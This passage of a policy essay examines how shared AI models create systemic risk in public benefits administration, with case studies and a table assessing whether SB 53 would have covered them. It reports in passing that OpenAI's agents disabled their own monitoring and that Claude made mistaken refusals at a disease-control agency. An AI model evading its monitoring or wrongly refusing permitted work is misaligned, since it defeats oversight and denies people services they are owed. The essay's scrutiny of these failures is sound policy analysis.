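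If many institutions depend on the same model, its bias or error appears in all of them at once. Hacker and colleagues call this danger single-model systemic risk. They add that different models trained on similar data can also fail together, so buying from several vendors may not remove the problem.

Individual offices can also miss a fault that they all share. Suppose 50 county offices use the same model and each handles 100 benefit claims a month. An update raises the share of wrongful refusals from 1% to 4%. Each office sees about three more a month, which it could attribute to chance. Across all 50, wrongful refusals rise from 50 a month to 200. A developer or central body that received every office's figures would notice the increase at once, and the developer could correct the model for everyone, which no single county could do. Claude's mistaken refusals at the disease-control agency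 likewise needed a fix from Anthropic and its partners.

The developer matters even more when the AI is an agent. If an agent with access to a welfare agency's case files disabled its own monitoring, as OpenAI's agents did, the agency would have little chance of finding the cause. The victim may not be a customer of the developer at all. The Australian government, for example, could not have prevented the breach of its Medicare portal by auditing its own software purchases.

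Most public-sector failures on record, however, still involve bad decisions by the user. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that an engineer working for the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency had used an off-the-shelf language model to identify Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. The tool marked more than 2,000 contracts as candidates. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each document, and it valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth only tens of thousands of dollars. The department said that staff reviewed the recommendations. A better model might have invented fewer figures, but someone still chose to give it only the opening pages and to have it judge which medical services veterans didn't need.

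In the same year, Deloitte partly refunded the Australian government for a A$440,000 review of the system that penalises unemployed people who miss their obligations. An academic had found references to works that didn't exist and an invented quotation from *Amato*, the court case that helped end Robodebt. Deloitte disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model. Neither the firm nor the department had checked the references properly before publication.

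No official inquiry like the Dutch or Australian ones seems to have traced mass wrongful benefit decisions to a general-purpose model yet. Agencies may have kept these models away from such decisions, or victims may not have discovered the cause. The Dutch and Australian schemes each ran for years before an official inquiry examined them. The reply is therefore a good argument about the future, but the evidence for it from benefits offices is limited so far.

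It also supports duties that current frontier laws don't contain. These could require a developer to tell every agency using a given version about a known fault and to collect error reports from customers. Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose whom they supply, or at least enough information for outside researchers to study the effects. They warn that disclosure doesn't guarantee accountability if people have no means of redress.

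Agencies would need their own duties even if developers accepted all of these. If Australia had used a frontier model to write its debt letters in 2016, the developer could have certified that the model spelled correctly, was secure and showed no racial bias. The debts would still have been unlawful, because the department had no right to calculate them from averaged income.

The first three questions in the table assume that SB 53 was in force at the time, and the last two cover what actually happened.

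| Case | Responsible actor covered? | Model or use covered? | Harm meets the definition? | Did a warning reach someone who could act? | Did that body stop or repair the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | No: a tax administration | No: a small classifier and recovery rules | No | Yes, from 2009, but officials and ministers didn't act | Partly: courts and parliament ended it in 2019; compensation continues |
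| Robodebt | No: a welfare department | No: arithmetic | No: losses built up over years | Yes, from 2014, but officials hid or ignored it | Yes, after lawsuits in 2019; refunds followed |
| Michigan's MiDAS | No: a state agency and its vendors | No: fixed rules | No | Yes, by spring 2015 | Partly: automated findings ended in 2015; damages took until 2022 or later |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | No: a city | No: a small model | No | Yes, through the city's own pilot | Yes: the city ended the project |
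| Veterans Affairs contracts | No: the department; at most the model's developer | Perhaps, depending on the model | No | Partly: staff reviewed the list, and journalists obtained the code | Unclear: the department could reject the tool's advice, but it had cancelled some contracts |
| Medicare portal breach | Yes: OpenAI | Probably | Probably not: no reported injury | Late: the government learned about three months afterwards | Unclear: the Australian government had no part in OpenAI's testing |
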